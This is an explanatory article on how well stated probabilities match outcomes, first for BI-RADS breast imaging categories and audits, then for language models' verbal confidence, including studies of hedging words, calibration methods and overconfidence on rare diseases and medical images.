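The cancer rate for "probably benign" findings also stays within the category's 2% limit. RSNA's *Six-Month Follow-Up Appropriate for BI-RADS 3 Findings on Mammography* describes a study by Wendie Berg and colleagues of 43,628 women given this label after a recall from screening. Of these, 810 (1.9%) had cancer. In *Utilization and Cancer Yield of Probably Benign Assessment Category*, Elezaby, Mao and colleagues found a cancer rate of 0.91% among 220,672 women given the label after a diagnostic mammogram.

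### When readers choose different categories

Two radiologists can each have acceptable cancer rates and still put the same woman in different categories. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology trainees each read the same 223 cases. They chose exactly the same category as an expert in 46.6% of readings without AI help and 47.6% with it.

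The trainee and the expert agreed much more often on whether to biopsy than on the exact category. In 90.9% of readings without AI, they agreed on whether the case belonged in category 4 or above, where biopsy begins. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because the trainees put only 15.1% of cases in those categories. If the expert did the same, random assignment in those proportions would produce agreement about 74% of the time. Roughly five out of six mismatches in category didn't affect whether the woman would be sent for a biopsy. Some of these would have affected when she came back, since "benign" means routine screening and "probably benign" means a return visit in six months.

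Agreement may be worse on ultrasound. *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* found only fair agreement on the final category overall. Agreement was substantial for category 5, but opinions varied on categories 3 and 4, and the choice between those two determines whether a biopsy is recommended.

### The same finding in different patients

Even if every radiologist assigned the same category to the same image, the chance of cancer in that category would still depend on which patients were imaged. Suppose, using invented figures, that a finding appears in 50% of women with breast cancer and 5% of women without it. One clinic screens women without symptoms, 1% of whom have cancer, and another sees women with worrying symptoms, 10% of whom have it.

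| Per 10,000 women | Screening clinic (1% have cancer) | Symptom clinic (10% have cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Have cancer and the finding | 50 of 100 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Have the finding but no cancer | 495 of 9,900 | 450 of 9,000 |
| All women with the finding | 545 | 950 |
| Chance of cancer, given the finding | 50/545 = 9% | 500/950 = 53% |

The calculation is shorter with odds. The finding multiplies the odds of cancer by ten, whatever they were before:

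$$\text{odds with the finding} = 10 \times \text{odds before}$$

In the screening clinic, the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 10/109, or 9%. In the symptom clinic, they rise from 1:9 to 10:9, which is 10/19, or 53%. The image is equally informative in both clinics, but the finding belongs in 4A in the first and in 4C in the second. (This assumes that the ratio of ten holds in both places. It may not, since cancers that cause symptoms are often larger and easier to see.)

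Real data show the same effect. In *Abnormal Interpretations by Indication for Examination for 401,548 Diagnostic Mammography Examinations* (2017), from the American research consortium BCSC, 19.6% of category 4 and 5 readings led to a cancer diagnosis within a year when the woman had come for short-interval follow-up, compared with 34.5% when she had come because of a lump. The two groups probably also differed in what the images showed, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

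The effect is more worrying for "probably benign". Radiologists are supposed to reserve this label for a few findings that earlier research has shown to be cancer less than 2% of the time. Women who have already had breast cancer start from a higher risk. In preliminary results that Berg presented in 2019, their cancer rate in this category could be as high as 15%. AuntMinnie's *BI-RADS 3 means biopsy with prior breast cancer history* reports that 26.1% of these women's "probably benign" lesions were biopsied, and that 62.2% of the biopsies found cancer. A 15% risk falls in the system's range for "moderate suspicion", which calls for an immediate biopsy.

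### What an audit can catch

An audit can reveal this kind of problem because it uses the clinic's own patients. If the symptom clinic copied the screening clinic's practice and labelled the finding 4A, about half of its 4A biopsies for that finding would show cancer, and the radiologists would know that the label was wrong for their patients. A similar change in patients can make an AI model poorly calibrated. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) gives separate benchmarks for screening and diagnostic mammograms and adds category 3 outcomes to the basic audit.

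But an audit measures the average cancer rate in a category, which can fall within the category's range even when the rates for groups within it do not. If the two invented clinics merged, each contributing 10,000 women, 550 of the 1,495 women with the finding would have cancer. The combined rate of 37% would put the finding in 4B, the wrong category for women from either clinic.

Small groups are even easier to miss. In the data Berg presented, women with a history of breast cancer made up 3.1% of those labelled "probably benign". If their cancer rate were 15% and everyone else's were 1.5%, the rate for the whole category would be 1.9%, and the clinic would pass its audit.

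Age has a similar effect at the Thai hospital. Its overall rate for 4B was 29.8%, well within the range. The rate was 6.7% (1 cancer in 15 cases) among patients aged 35 or under, which is too low for the category, and 51.4% (19 in 37) among those over 60, which is slightly too high. Neither age-group rate is reliable with so few cases, and a clinic that audits by age will often have numbers this small. Even with 169 lesions, the 95% confidence interval for the 4A rate on MRI ran from 9.3 to 20.4%, so the true rate could have been just inside the limit.

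Audits also depend on knowing what happened to the patients. In the US database, Elezaby and Li's team had pathology results for 73% of the category 4 mammograms. For "probably benign" lesions, they and other researchers usually want two years of follow-up or a biopsy. A clinic therefore learns about its mistakes late, and it may never learn what happened to women who go elsewhere.

### Unneeded biopsies, and the reply

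Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that the thresholds for categories 3 and 4A cause much of the unnecessary follow-up and biopsy in breast screening. In one hospital's series of 2,433 biopsies, 44.5% were for 4A lesions, and about 8.8% of those lesions were cancer. Among women under 35, the rate was 2.7%. Biopsies can cause pain, bleeding and infection. After ten years of annual screening, 7 to 12% of women have had a biopsy that found no cancer.

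They would tighten the criteria for biopsy in 4A by giving more weight to the details of the lesion and the patient's circumstances, possibly with help from AI. That is reasonable, but the 2.7% figure is still above the 2% threshold for biopsy, so it doesn't show that radiologists are breaking the system's rules. Sparing these young women a biopsy would require a higher threshold, or some way of telling in advance which one of the 37 has cancer. The Thai data better support an exception, since none of the 144 category 4A lesions in patients aged 35 or under was cancer, though the true rate could still be about 2%.

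A low cancer rate per biopsy still adds up to many cancers over many biopsies. In the US database, the 4A biopsies that Elezaby and Li's team could trace found 1,274 cancers, and a rule that spared most women with 4A findings a biopsy would have delayed some of those diagnoses.

The dispute over category 3 is about how long to wait before the first follow-up. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite a cancer rate of only 0.39% at two years, and some screening programmes now allow 12 months instead of six. Berg defends six months because most of the cancers in her study were diagnosed at or right after that visit. That timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, since doctors tend to find cancers when they look for them. Her stronger point is that, among invasive cancers found within six months that had lymph node results, 12% had already spread to the nodes. That doesn't show how many more would have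 spread in another six months.

Another reply is that the system is less rigid than it looks in the table. According to *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management*, the system's fifth edition, from 2013, separated the category from the management advice. A radiologist can therefore call a lesion "probably benign" and still recommend a biopsy for a woman who would find it too distressing to wait. This helps when a patient's preferences are unusual, but if her risk is unusual, as it is after an earlier breast cancer, the stated chance of cancer is still wrong even if the advice is right.

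The College can also move a finding to another category when the evidence changes. Under earlier editions, radiologists generally rated a single widened milk duct as 4A, which meant a biopsy. Later studies found that it was rarely cancer in women with no symptoms and no other suspicious features, and v2025 lets radiologists call it benign in those women.

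## What language models mean by "likely"

Each breast imaging category has a stated range of cancer probabilities, which a clinic can check by counting how many patients in that category have cancer. A language model's "likely" usually has no such definition. Sometimes another program has already calculated a probability, and the model puts it into words. At other times the model judges how likely its own answer is to be right, without a calculated probability. A model can do one of these tasks well without being good at the other.

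### The numbers that models give for the words

The simplest test is to ask a model what a word means. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) asked four chatbots patient-style questions about ten words and compared the chatbots' numbers with the European bands and with averages for lay readers.

| Word | Official European band | Lay readers | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
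|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01 to 0.1% | 10% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Common | 1 to 10% | 59% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Possible | none | 43% | 24.7% | 55.5% | 13.8% | 26.2% |
| Likely | none | 72% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 66.8% | 67.8% |

A patient who asked one of these chatbots what "common" meant in a leaflet could have got an answer anywhere from 17 to 66%, although in the leaflet the word means 10% at most. For "rare", the chatbots' figures were closer to the official band than lay readers' estimates are, but still 16 to 60 times its upper limit.

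The researchers had instructed the chatbots to give these numbers. Without that instruction, ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 30.9%. The chatbots omitted numbers more often when the question sounded anxious or was about a severe condition. When they had to give a number, an anxious tone or a severe condition significantly changed it for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word. These chatbots date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

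Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 words without a medical context. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people in 20 older studies, and most of their numbers were close to people's. The exception was "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and about 37% for people. The models' numbers also varied more for this word than for any other. People are split on it too, with some placing it near zero and others near 50%.

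Except for terms with fixed meanings, such as "impossible" and "even chance", the models assigned the words somewhat higher probabilities than people did. Petridis and colleagues infer that readers will underestimate the probability a model attaches to a word. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" would then be too reassured.

That inference holds only if a model chooses words in line with its own definitions, which Petridis and colleagues also tested. They gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 percentage points from the original number, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away. A model that always answered 50 would be about 25 points away, and four models, all small, did worse than that.

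### Putting a known probability into words

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) set up a task closer to clinical use by simulating a prediction program that reports 100 probabilities for an event instead of one. The center of these numbers shows how likely the event is, and their spread shows how uncertain the prediction is.

The researchers gave these numbers to nine language models, which chose one description from each of two seven-step scales. The likelihood scale ran from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and the uncertainty scale from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers combined ten levels of likelihood, from 5% to 95%, with ten levels of uncertainty, and presented each combination in six settings: cancer, drug anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), floods, gambling, restaurant recommendations and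 hikes to see the northern lights.

Each model saw every prompt ten times. Its consistency score is the share of pairs among the ten replies that used the same word. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call their other measure calibration, but it doesn't compare stated probabilities with outcomes. It checks whether stronger words go with higher numbers, so "order score" is a clearer name:

$$\text{order score} = \frac{J}{J_{\max}} \times \frac{\log w}{\log 7}$$

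$J$ is the number of pairs of predictions with different words in which the stronger word went to the higher number, with a pair of equal numbers counting as half. $J_{\max}$ is the total number of pairs with different words, and $w$ is how many of the seven words the model used. Suppose a model calls 15% and 35% "unlikely", and 25% and 65% "likely". Three of the four pairs are in the right order (all but 35% and 25%), so the first fraction is 0.75. Because the model used only two of the seven words, the second fraction is 0.36 and the score falls to 0.27.

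| Model | Order score, likelihood | Order score, uncertainty | Consistency, likelihood | Consistency, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
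| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

A model can be consistent and still use poorly chosen words. DeepSeek R1 7B nearly always repeated its likelihood word, but it had the lowest order score for likelihood. The setting also affected most models' order scores, though it had little effect on GPT-5.4's. These effects followed no regular pattern, so a hospital could not predict how a model will do on cancer from how it does on floods.

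GPT-5.4 put likelihoods in almost perfect order, but a model could do that and still call a 30% risk "very likely", so the researchers also compared the models' choices with published probability ranges for the same words, including those of the UN's climate panel. On average, GPT-5.4's choices were 8 percentage points from the middle of the range, and the other models' were 24 to 41 points away. GPT-5.4's ordering also depended somewhat on its word list. Its order score fell to 0.79 on a five-word scale.

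All nine models tended to choose words that were too strong, which would lead readers to overestimate the probability. Petridis and colleagues predicted the opposite. The studies used different benchmarks for what the words mean, and small models often choose words in ways that don't match how they define them. For GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, the average bias was only 1 percentage point, so the disagreement matters little for that model.

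Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether the models chose badly because they couldn't summarise 100 numbers. They put the two summary figures in the prompt: the most probable value and a "prior sample size", which is larger when the program is more certain. The order scores didn't improve for any model, and several of the small ones did slightly worse. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in turning a number into a word.

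That is convincing for likelihood, where a model could read "0.75" and still choose the wrong word, but less so for uncertainty. There is no convention for whether a prior sample size of 250 makes a prediction "somewhat" or "highly" certain, so a statistician would need a rule too.

The uncertainty scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Even the most uncertain predictions in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have been wrong for all of them. But a model loses points for leaving words unused, and one that used three of the seven words in perfect order would score 0.56. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the actual spread of the predictions, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, and part of the remaining shortfall may come from correctly avoiding words that would overstate the uncertainty.

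A hospital can avoid this problem if its prediction program already produces a probability. A few lines of ordinary code can look up the matching word in an agreed table, so that 72%, for example, always gets the same word.

### Hedges on a model's own answers

When a model states how likely its own answer is to be right, it can't take the word from a table, because there is no calculated probability to look up. Researchers can still compare the model's words with outcomes, as Wang and colleagues did for radiologists' phrases.

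In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of models' answers to short factual questions indicates whether those answers are right. They collected people's ratings of how confident various hedged sentences sound and trained a small program to score new sentences the same way. When the models simply answered the questions, their wording was mostly a poor guide to whether they were right. On one hard set of questions, GPT-5's wording had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

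Telling models to hedge when uncertain helped some much more than others. On the same questions, the instruction raised the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.62 to 0.82 and cut its calibration error (ECE) from 0.54 to 0.20. GPT-5 improved only to 0.53. Developers therefore can't assume an instruction that works for one model will work for another.

These tests score a phrase by how confident it sounds to people. A model's "likely" could be useful even if it differed from a person's, provided that someone measured how often the diagnoses the model called "likely" were correct.

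### A dictionary fitted to outcomes

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled a table of 115 phrases with the probabilities that people attach to them, drawing on four earlier publications, including the pooled analysis by Vogel and colleagues. They then prompted models to include such phrases in their answers. The human values separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that its wrong answers tended to sound more confident than its right ones.

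The alternative is to ignore what people mean by a phrase and count how often the model is right when it uses it. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines the value of a phrase in this way:

$$\text{value of a phrase} = \frac{\text{right answers that contain it}}{\text{all answers that contain it}}$$

Answers often contain several phrases, such as "I think" and "very likely" together. The method of Duan and colleagues, called VOCAL, gives each phrase a value and takes the average of the values in an answer, $c$, as the model's confidence in it. It then adjusts the values to make the following penalty as small as possible over all the answers:

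$$-z \log c - (1-z)\log(1-c)$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The penalty is large when a wrong answer has a high $c$ or a right answer has a low $c$. If every answer contained exactly one phrase, the best value for each phrase would be the fraction of answers containing it that were right. An extra term pulls the values of similarly worded phrases towards each other, because rare phrases appear in too few answers to give reliable values on their own.

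The table shows some of the values for GPT-4o on a set of science exam questions.

| Phrase | Value for people | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

Duan and colleagues take such gaps as evidence of a fundamental mismatch between the model and people. Some mismatch is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for its size. VOCAL learned values for many phrases from only 300 questions per set, so a handful of wrong answers could produce a value of 0% for "likely".

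The full list gives more reason for doubt. "Very likely" has the same value, 0.355, as seven other expressions, including "because" and "closely tied", which hardly express confidence. Two other phrases share the value 0.645, as far above 0.5 as 0.355 is below it. These look like rare phrases whose values were each moved slightly above or below 0.5 by a few answers.

The values for GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical exam questions are even stranger, with 99.7% for "likely" and 0.8% for "highly likely". Both models are also old (GPT-4o is from 2024 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023), so their values are weak evidence about the models hospitals might use now.

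Even so, the fitted values separated right answers from wrong ones better than the human values did. For GPT-4o on the school maths problems, the AUROC rose from 0.41 to about 0.6. A bad value for a rare phrase has little effect on this measure, because the phrase appears in few answers.

### When the model or the questions change

A fitted value has a reference class, just as a side-effect frequency does. It applies to one model answering one kind of question. This example uses invented counts for a model that answers routine and difficult diagnostic questions:

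| Phrase | Right on routine cases | Right on difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 90 of 100 (90%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Likely | 56 of 80 (70%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Nearly certain | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

A hospital that fitted its dictionary on the routine cases would take "likely" to mean 70%. It would then overestimate the accuracy of the model's "likely" answers on the difficult cases by 30 percentage points. Of the two frequent phrases, "almost certain" still marks the answers that are more often correct. The value for "nearly certain" is useless in both columns, since one more right answer on the routine cases would raise it from 50 to 67%.

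Real models show a similar pattern. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compared phrases with the models' internal confidence and found that the confidence behind a given phrase varied between sets of questions, though the phrases' ranking stayed mostly the same. In the study by Duan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's "not completely confident" had a fitted value of 76% on science questions and 0.3% on medical ones. Instability probably accounts for much of that difference.

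Rankings also carry over between models to some extent. When Duan and colleagues fitted the values on one model's answers to the science questions and applied them to another model's answers, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.72. The probabilities may still be wrong for the second model.

The probabilities can be accurate if the type of question stays the same. After a further statistical correction, VOCAL's calibration error for GPT-4o on the medical exam questions fell from 0.13 to 0.03. Duan and colleagues tested the correction on questions they had held back, but these came from the same exam set. A hospital would have to repeat its own count whenever the developer updated the model, and it might never see enough patients with rare diseases to include those diseases in the count.

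### Training hedges to match consistency

Another way to detect a model's doubt is to ask it the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. On one of the medical exam questions, this gave a better warning than the model's wording. The question describes a 50-year-old man with stomach pain, weight loss and swollen feet. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it was "fairly confident" in a cause that was wrong. When Duan and colleagues had it answer five more times without hedging, it gave three different causes, and only one of the five answers was right.

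Eikema and colleagues use such disagreement to teach a model when to hedge, in a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They ask the model each question ten times. For each answer, they calculate the share of the other answers that don't contradict it and add a phrase that people associate with that share. "Likely" stands for 55 to 70%, for example, and "very likely" for 80 to 90%. They then train the model on these hedged answers, without needing anyone to supply the right ones, so that it learns to choose a suitable phrase without being asked repeatedly.

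The training is evaluated with a faithfulness score, which compares how certain an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. A score of 1 means the two match, and 0.5 is what a model would get if its wording were unrelated to its consistency. For OLMo 2 13B, an openly available model, the training raised the score from 0.52 to 0.78 on the trivia questions it was designed around, with similar gains on two other question sets. Simply asking the model to express uncertainty raised the score only to about 0.6. After training, the share of right answers fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the question set.

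But a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose it has learned to connect an itchy, scaly rash so strongly with eczema that it answers "eczema" ten times out of ten. After the training, it would write that eczema is "certain", even for a patient whose rash is a rare skin lymphoma. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent confident errors.

Tao and colleagues tried similar training on another model, Qwen3 8B, and compared its hedges with whether its answers were correct. On one set of questions, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On a harder set, the calibration error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Training on consistency can help identify which answers to check, but it leaves the stated confidence far from the actual accuracy when the model knows little about the subject.

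Faithful Uncertainty Tuning also produces wording that could confuse a clinician. If the model's preferred answer agrees with only a quarter of its other attempts, the method labels that answer "unlikely". Asked who directed a film, the trained model gave its best guess by saying the director was "unlikely" to be that person. About 54% of its trivia answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". In diagnosis, too, the leading possibility may have a probability of only 25%. A doctor who read "it is unlikely that this is sarcoidosis" would probably rule out sarcoidosis, even though it was the model's leading diagnosis.

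### Other languages

Most of this research is in English. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, also covered French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. They used GPT-5 mini to write hedged answers in each language and had native speakers rate how confident the answers sounded. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weakest hedges as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers rated the strongest ones as less confident.

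These differences may not reflect how people in each country understand doubt. GPT-5 mini wrote the hedges separately for each language, so the weakest Italian phrases may have been stronger than the weakest English ones. Only seven to ten people per language gave usable ratings.

The evidence on calibration is stronger. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of openly available models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. The models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language except French, where the difference could have been due to chance. Calibration still differed by language after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The models were small to medium-sized and the questions covered general knowledge, so the size of the gap may differ for a leading model making a diagnosis.

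Asking these models for a percentage instead of a phrase made calibration worse on average. Some of the percentages were below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing on these four-option questions. Results for other models are mixed. In English tests by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's percentages separated right from wrong answers better than its hedges did on two of three question sets, but were less well calibrated on those two sets.

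## Verbal confidence on unfamiliar cases

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 100 patients with common conditions. The model states about 90% confidence each time and gets 88 diagnoses right. The hospital then tests it on 100 patients with diseases that hardly appeared in its training data. The model again states about 90% confidence each time but gets only five right. Its stated confidence stayed the same even though its accuracy fell sharply.

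A clinician can't detect this drift from a single reply, because the reply looks the same in both groups. The risk is greatest with unfamiliar cases, such as a very rare disease or a new kind of image, which are unlike those the model was trained or tested on.

### Rare diseases

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the records of 2,000 real patients with confirmed genetic diagnoses. Each record listed findings such as seizures or short stature. The models named up to five diseases in order of likelihood and stated a confidence for each. The researchers grouped the cases by how common the disease is, counting a disease as ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 100,000 people. The table shows how often the models ranked the correct disease first.

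| Models | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7.2 to 40.6% | 0.7 to 4.6% |
| Five medical models | 35.6 to 46.9% | 3.6 to 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |

The eight small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, still stated far too much confidence on the ultra-rare cases. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the largest of the eight, the calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the ultra-rare ones, and accuracy fell from about 41% to 4%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was around 80% in both groups.

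Accuracy also fell steeply within the ultra-rare group. The same model was right for 18.2% of patients whose disease affects 1 to 9 people in a million, and for 0.4% of those whose disease affects fewer than one in a million.

Some of the contrast comes from a few famous diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for over a third of the less rare cases in the full collection from which the sample came. When Jiang and colleagues gave each disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on the less rare diseases dropped from about 40% to about 10%, and their accuracy on the ultra-rare ones was still below 5%. Accuracy may depend on how much has been written about a disease rather than how many people have it. The researchers cite another study, based on published case reports, which found that accuracy did not decline with rarity but was linked to how often a disease appears in the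 medical literature. A hospital therefore can't rely on prevalence alone to tell which cases are unfamiliar to a model.

The best result, 22.4%, is slightly inflated because DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning switched on returned an answer for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and the unanswered cases were harder. On the cases it answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points. All three of these stronger configurations come from one developer, so their results don't show how the leading GPT, Claude or Gemini models would do.

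### A limit that better confidence can't lift

Stated confidence can be used for selective prediction, in which a system endorses only the answers it is most confident in and defers the other cases for review. This can work only if enough of the system's answers are correct.

Suppose a model is right on a fraction $p$ of $N$ cases, and the system endorses a fraction $c$ of them. There are $pN$ right answers in total and $cN$ endorsed ones. The endorsed group can't contain more right answers than exist, or more than its own size, so

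$$\text{accuracy of endorsed answers} \le \frac{\min(pN,\; cN)}{cN} = \min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the small models on ultra-rare diseases, named the right disease first in 4.6% of cases, which would be 46 of 1,000 patients. If the system endorsed its 100 most confident answers, and those included all 46 right ones, 46% of the endorsed answers would be right. For 90% of its endorsed answers to be right, it could endorse at most 51 of the 1,000, and only if its confidence ranked the answers almost perfectly.

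Recalibration can't raise this ceiling, because it changes the confidence scores but not the answers. Even excellent discrimination isn't enough when accuracy is this low. Qwen2.5-VL-32B separated its right answers from its wrong ones very well on the ultra-rare cases, with an AUROC of 0.905, but its accuracy was 4.3%, so at most 43% of its most confident 10% of answers could be right. The actual result was much worse because many answers had the same confidence. The closest available group to a top 10% contained 16% of the cases, and 16% of those answers were right.

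Llama's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.51. It varied so little that endorsing the most confident answers meant endorsing 92% of all answers, and only 5% of those endorsed were right.

The three DeepSeek configurations were each right on more than 10% of the ultra-rare cases, so the ceiling at 10% does not limit them. The results reported by Jiang and colleagues imply that 69 to 79% of these models' most confident tenth of answers were right, if ties in confidence are broken in the models' favour. With ties broken at random, only one of the three configurations reached 50%.

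These results also depend on complete records. The patients' findings had been compiled after diagnosis, when doctors knew what to look for. When the researchers removed the most informative 30% of each patient's findings, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning fell from 18.6% to 5.6% on the ultra-rare cases. At that accuracy, at most 56% of its most confident 10% of answers could be right, and only 21.5% were. The findings available at a first appointment may be closer to these reduced records than to the original ones.

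The ceiling is less strict if the system only has to include the right disease somewhere in its list of five. Under that definition, 50% accuracy on a tenth of the cases is impossible for four of the eight small models instead of all eight. This definition may suit a specialist who reads the whole list, but listing a disease among five is a weaker claim than endorsing it as the diagnosis.

### The gap between the first two candidates

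The answer that looks most certain is sometimes wrong. Exomiser, a program that clinicians use for rare diseases, compares a patient's findings with stored profiles and scores each gene. When Jiang and colleagues ran it without DNA data, it ranked the right gene first in only 13.3% of the ultra-rare cases.

Exomiser's top score couldn't be used to pick out its better answers, because 228 cases were tied at the cutoff. The gap between its first and second scores was more useful. In the tenth of cases with the largest gap, it was right 29.0% of the time. That estimate is quite uncertain (17.7 to 42.7%), and about seven in ten of the answers endorsed this way would still be wrong.

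The gap helps because a score can contain a part that has nothing to do with which candidate is right. If $b$ is the part shared by all candidates for one patient and $r$ is the part specific to each candidate, then

$$s_1 - s_2 = (b + r_1) - (b + r_2) = r_1 - r_2$$

Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes whatever raises all the scores equally. Suppose one patient has a long list of findings, so every candidate diagnosis scores high and the top two get 90 and 89. Another patient has a short list, and the top two get 60 and 40. A system that requires a high top score would accept the first patient's diagnosis, even though the top two are almost tied, while a system that requires a large gap would accept the second patient's.

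But the shared part may also show whether any candidate fits the patient well. In the researchers' tests on other tasks, such as finding evidence for scientific claims, the gap was often the worst signal of whether a right answer was available at all. This is a serious weakness when a patient has a newly described disease that isn't yet in the database, because the program could rank one candidate far ahead of the others when all of them are wrong.

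The researchers' own ranking program did better, getting 81.0% of the top tenth right when they used the gap and 45.8% when they used the top score. But one curator's account had created 98.7% of the patient records, and the same curator had written many of the disease profiles. When the researchers removed every profile entry supported by the publication that described the patient, the 81.0% fell to 12.3%, though they consider this control too strict. On three independent collections of ultra-rare cases, the program's overall accuracy was 23.0%, ranging from 0 to 53.8% between collections.

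The gap can also exclude patients whom the program could help. The program gave no endorsement for any of the 217 sampled patients with only one or two recorded findings. Yet it put the right disease first for 19.4% of them, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings. Clinicians may also take a missing endorsement as a sign that the answer is wrong.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that a hospital would need about 26,600 ultra-rare cases to guarantee 80% accuracy on the top tenth, more than five times as many as in their full collection. The guarantee could still fail for diseases absent from those cases.

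### Medical images

Stated confidence also drifts when models answer questions about images. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on medical images. The table shows the results for one of them, Google's medical model MedGemma 4B, before and after they trained it to state its confidence more accurately. The training used 4,000 questions from the first of the three sets.

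| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% | 80.5% | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 46.3% | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 23.4% | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |

If the untrained model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was about 85% on the first set, 90% on the second and 89% on the third. Its stated confidence would then have been about the same whether it was right a quarter of the time or 70% of the time. The other model, Qwen2-VL 7B, was worse calibrated before training, with an ECE of 0.790 on the hardest set.

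To train the models, the researchers made four versions of each question: the original, one with the image replaced by a black square, one with different wrong options, and one with both changes. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its stated confidence. The training also rewarded changes in confidence that matched changes in accuracy between versions. For example, if blacking out the X-ray cut accuracy from 80% to 30%, confidence should also drop by 50 points.

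Training greatly reduced the calibration error on the two sets it hadn't used. On the first set, the expected calibration error rose slightly, perhaps because the method also moves confidence towards the middle of the scale. But the model became much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones on that set.

On MedXpertQA, the trained model's confidence still didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy was about what guessing among four options would give, so many of its right answers were probably lucky, and nothing in the model would distinguish a lucky guess from a wrong one. The lower confidence is useful as a warning about the whole set, but it doesn't help a doctor choose which answers to check.

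These results don't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the three sets differ in difficulty as well as content. MedXpertQA requires several steps of clinical reasoning, which a small model might fail even on a familiar kind of image. A test with easy questions about unfamiliar images would separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

Larger models aren't necessarily safer. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Park and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on three other sets of image questions. All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points, and the bigger ones were no better calibrated. (These figures measure confidence by how often 20 repeated answers agreed.)

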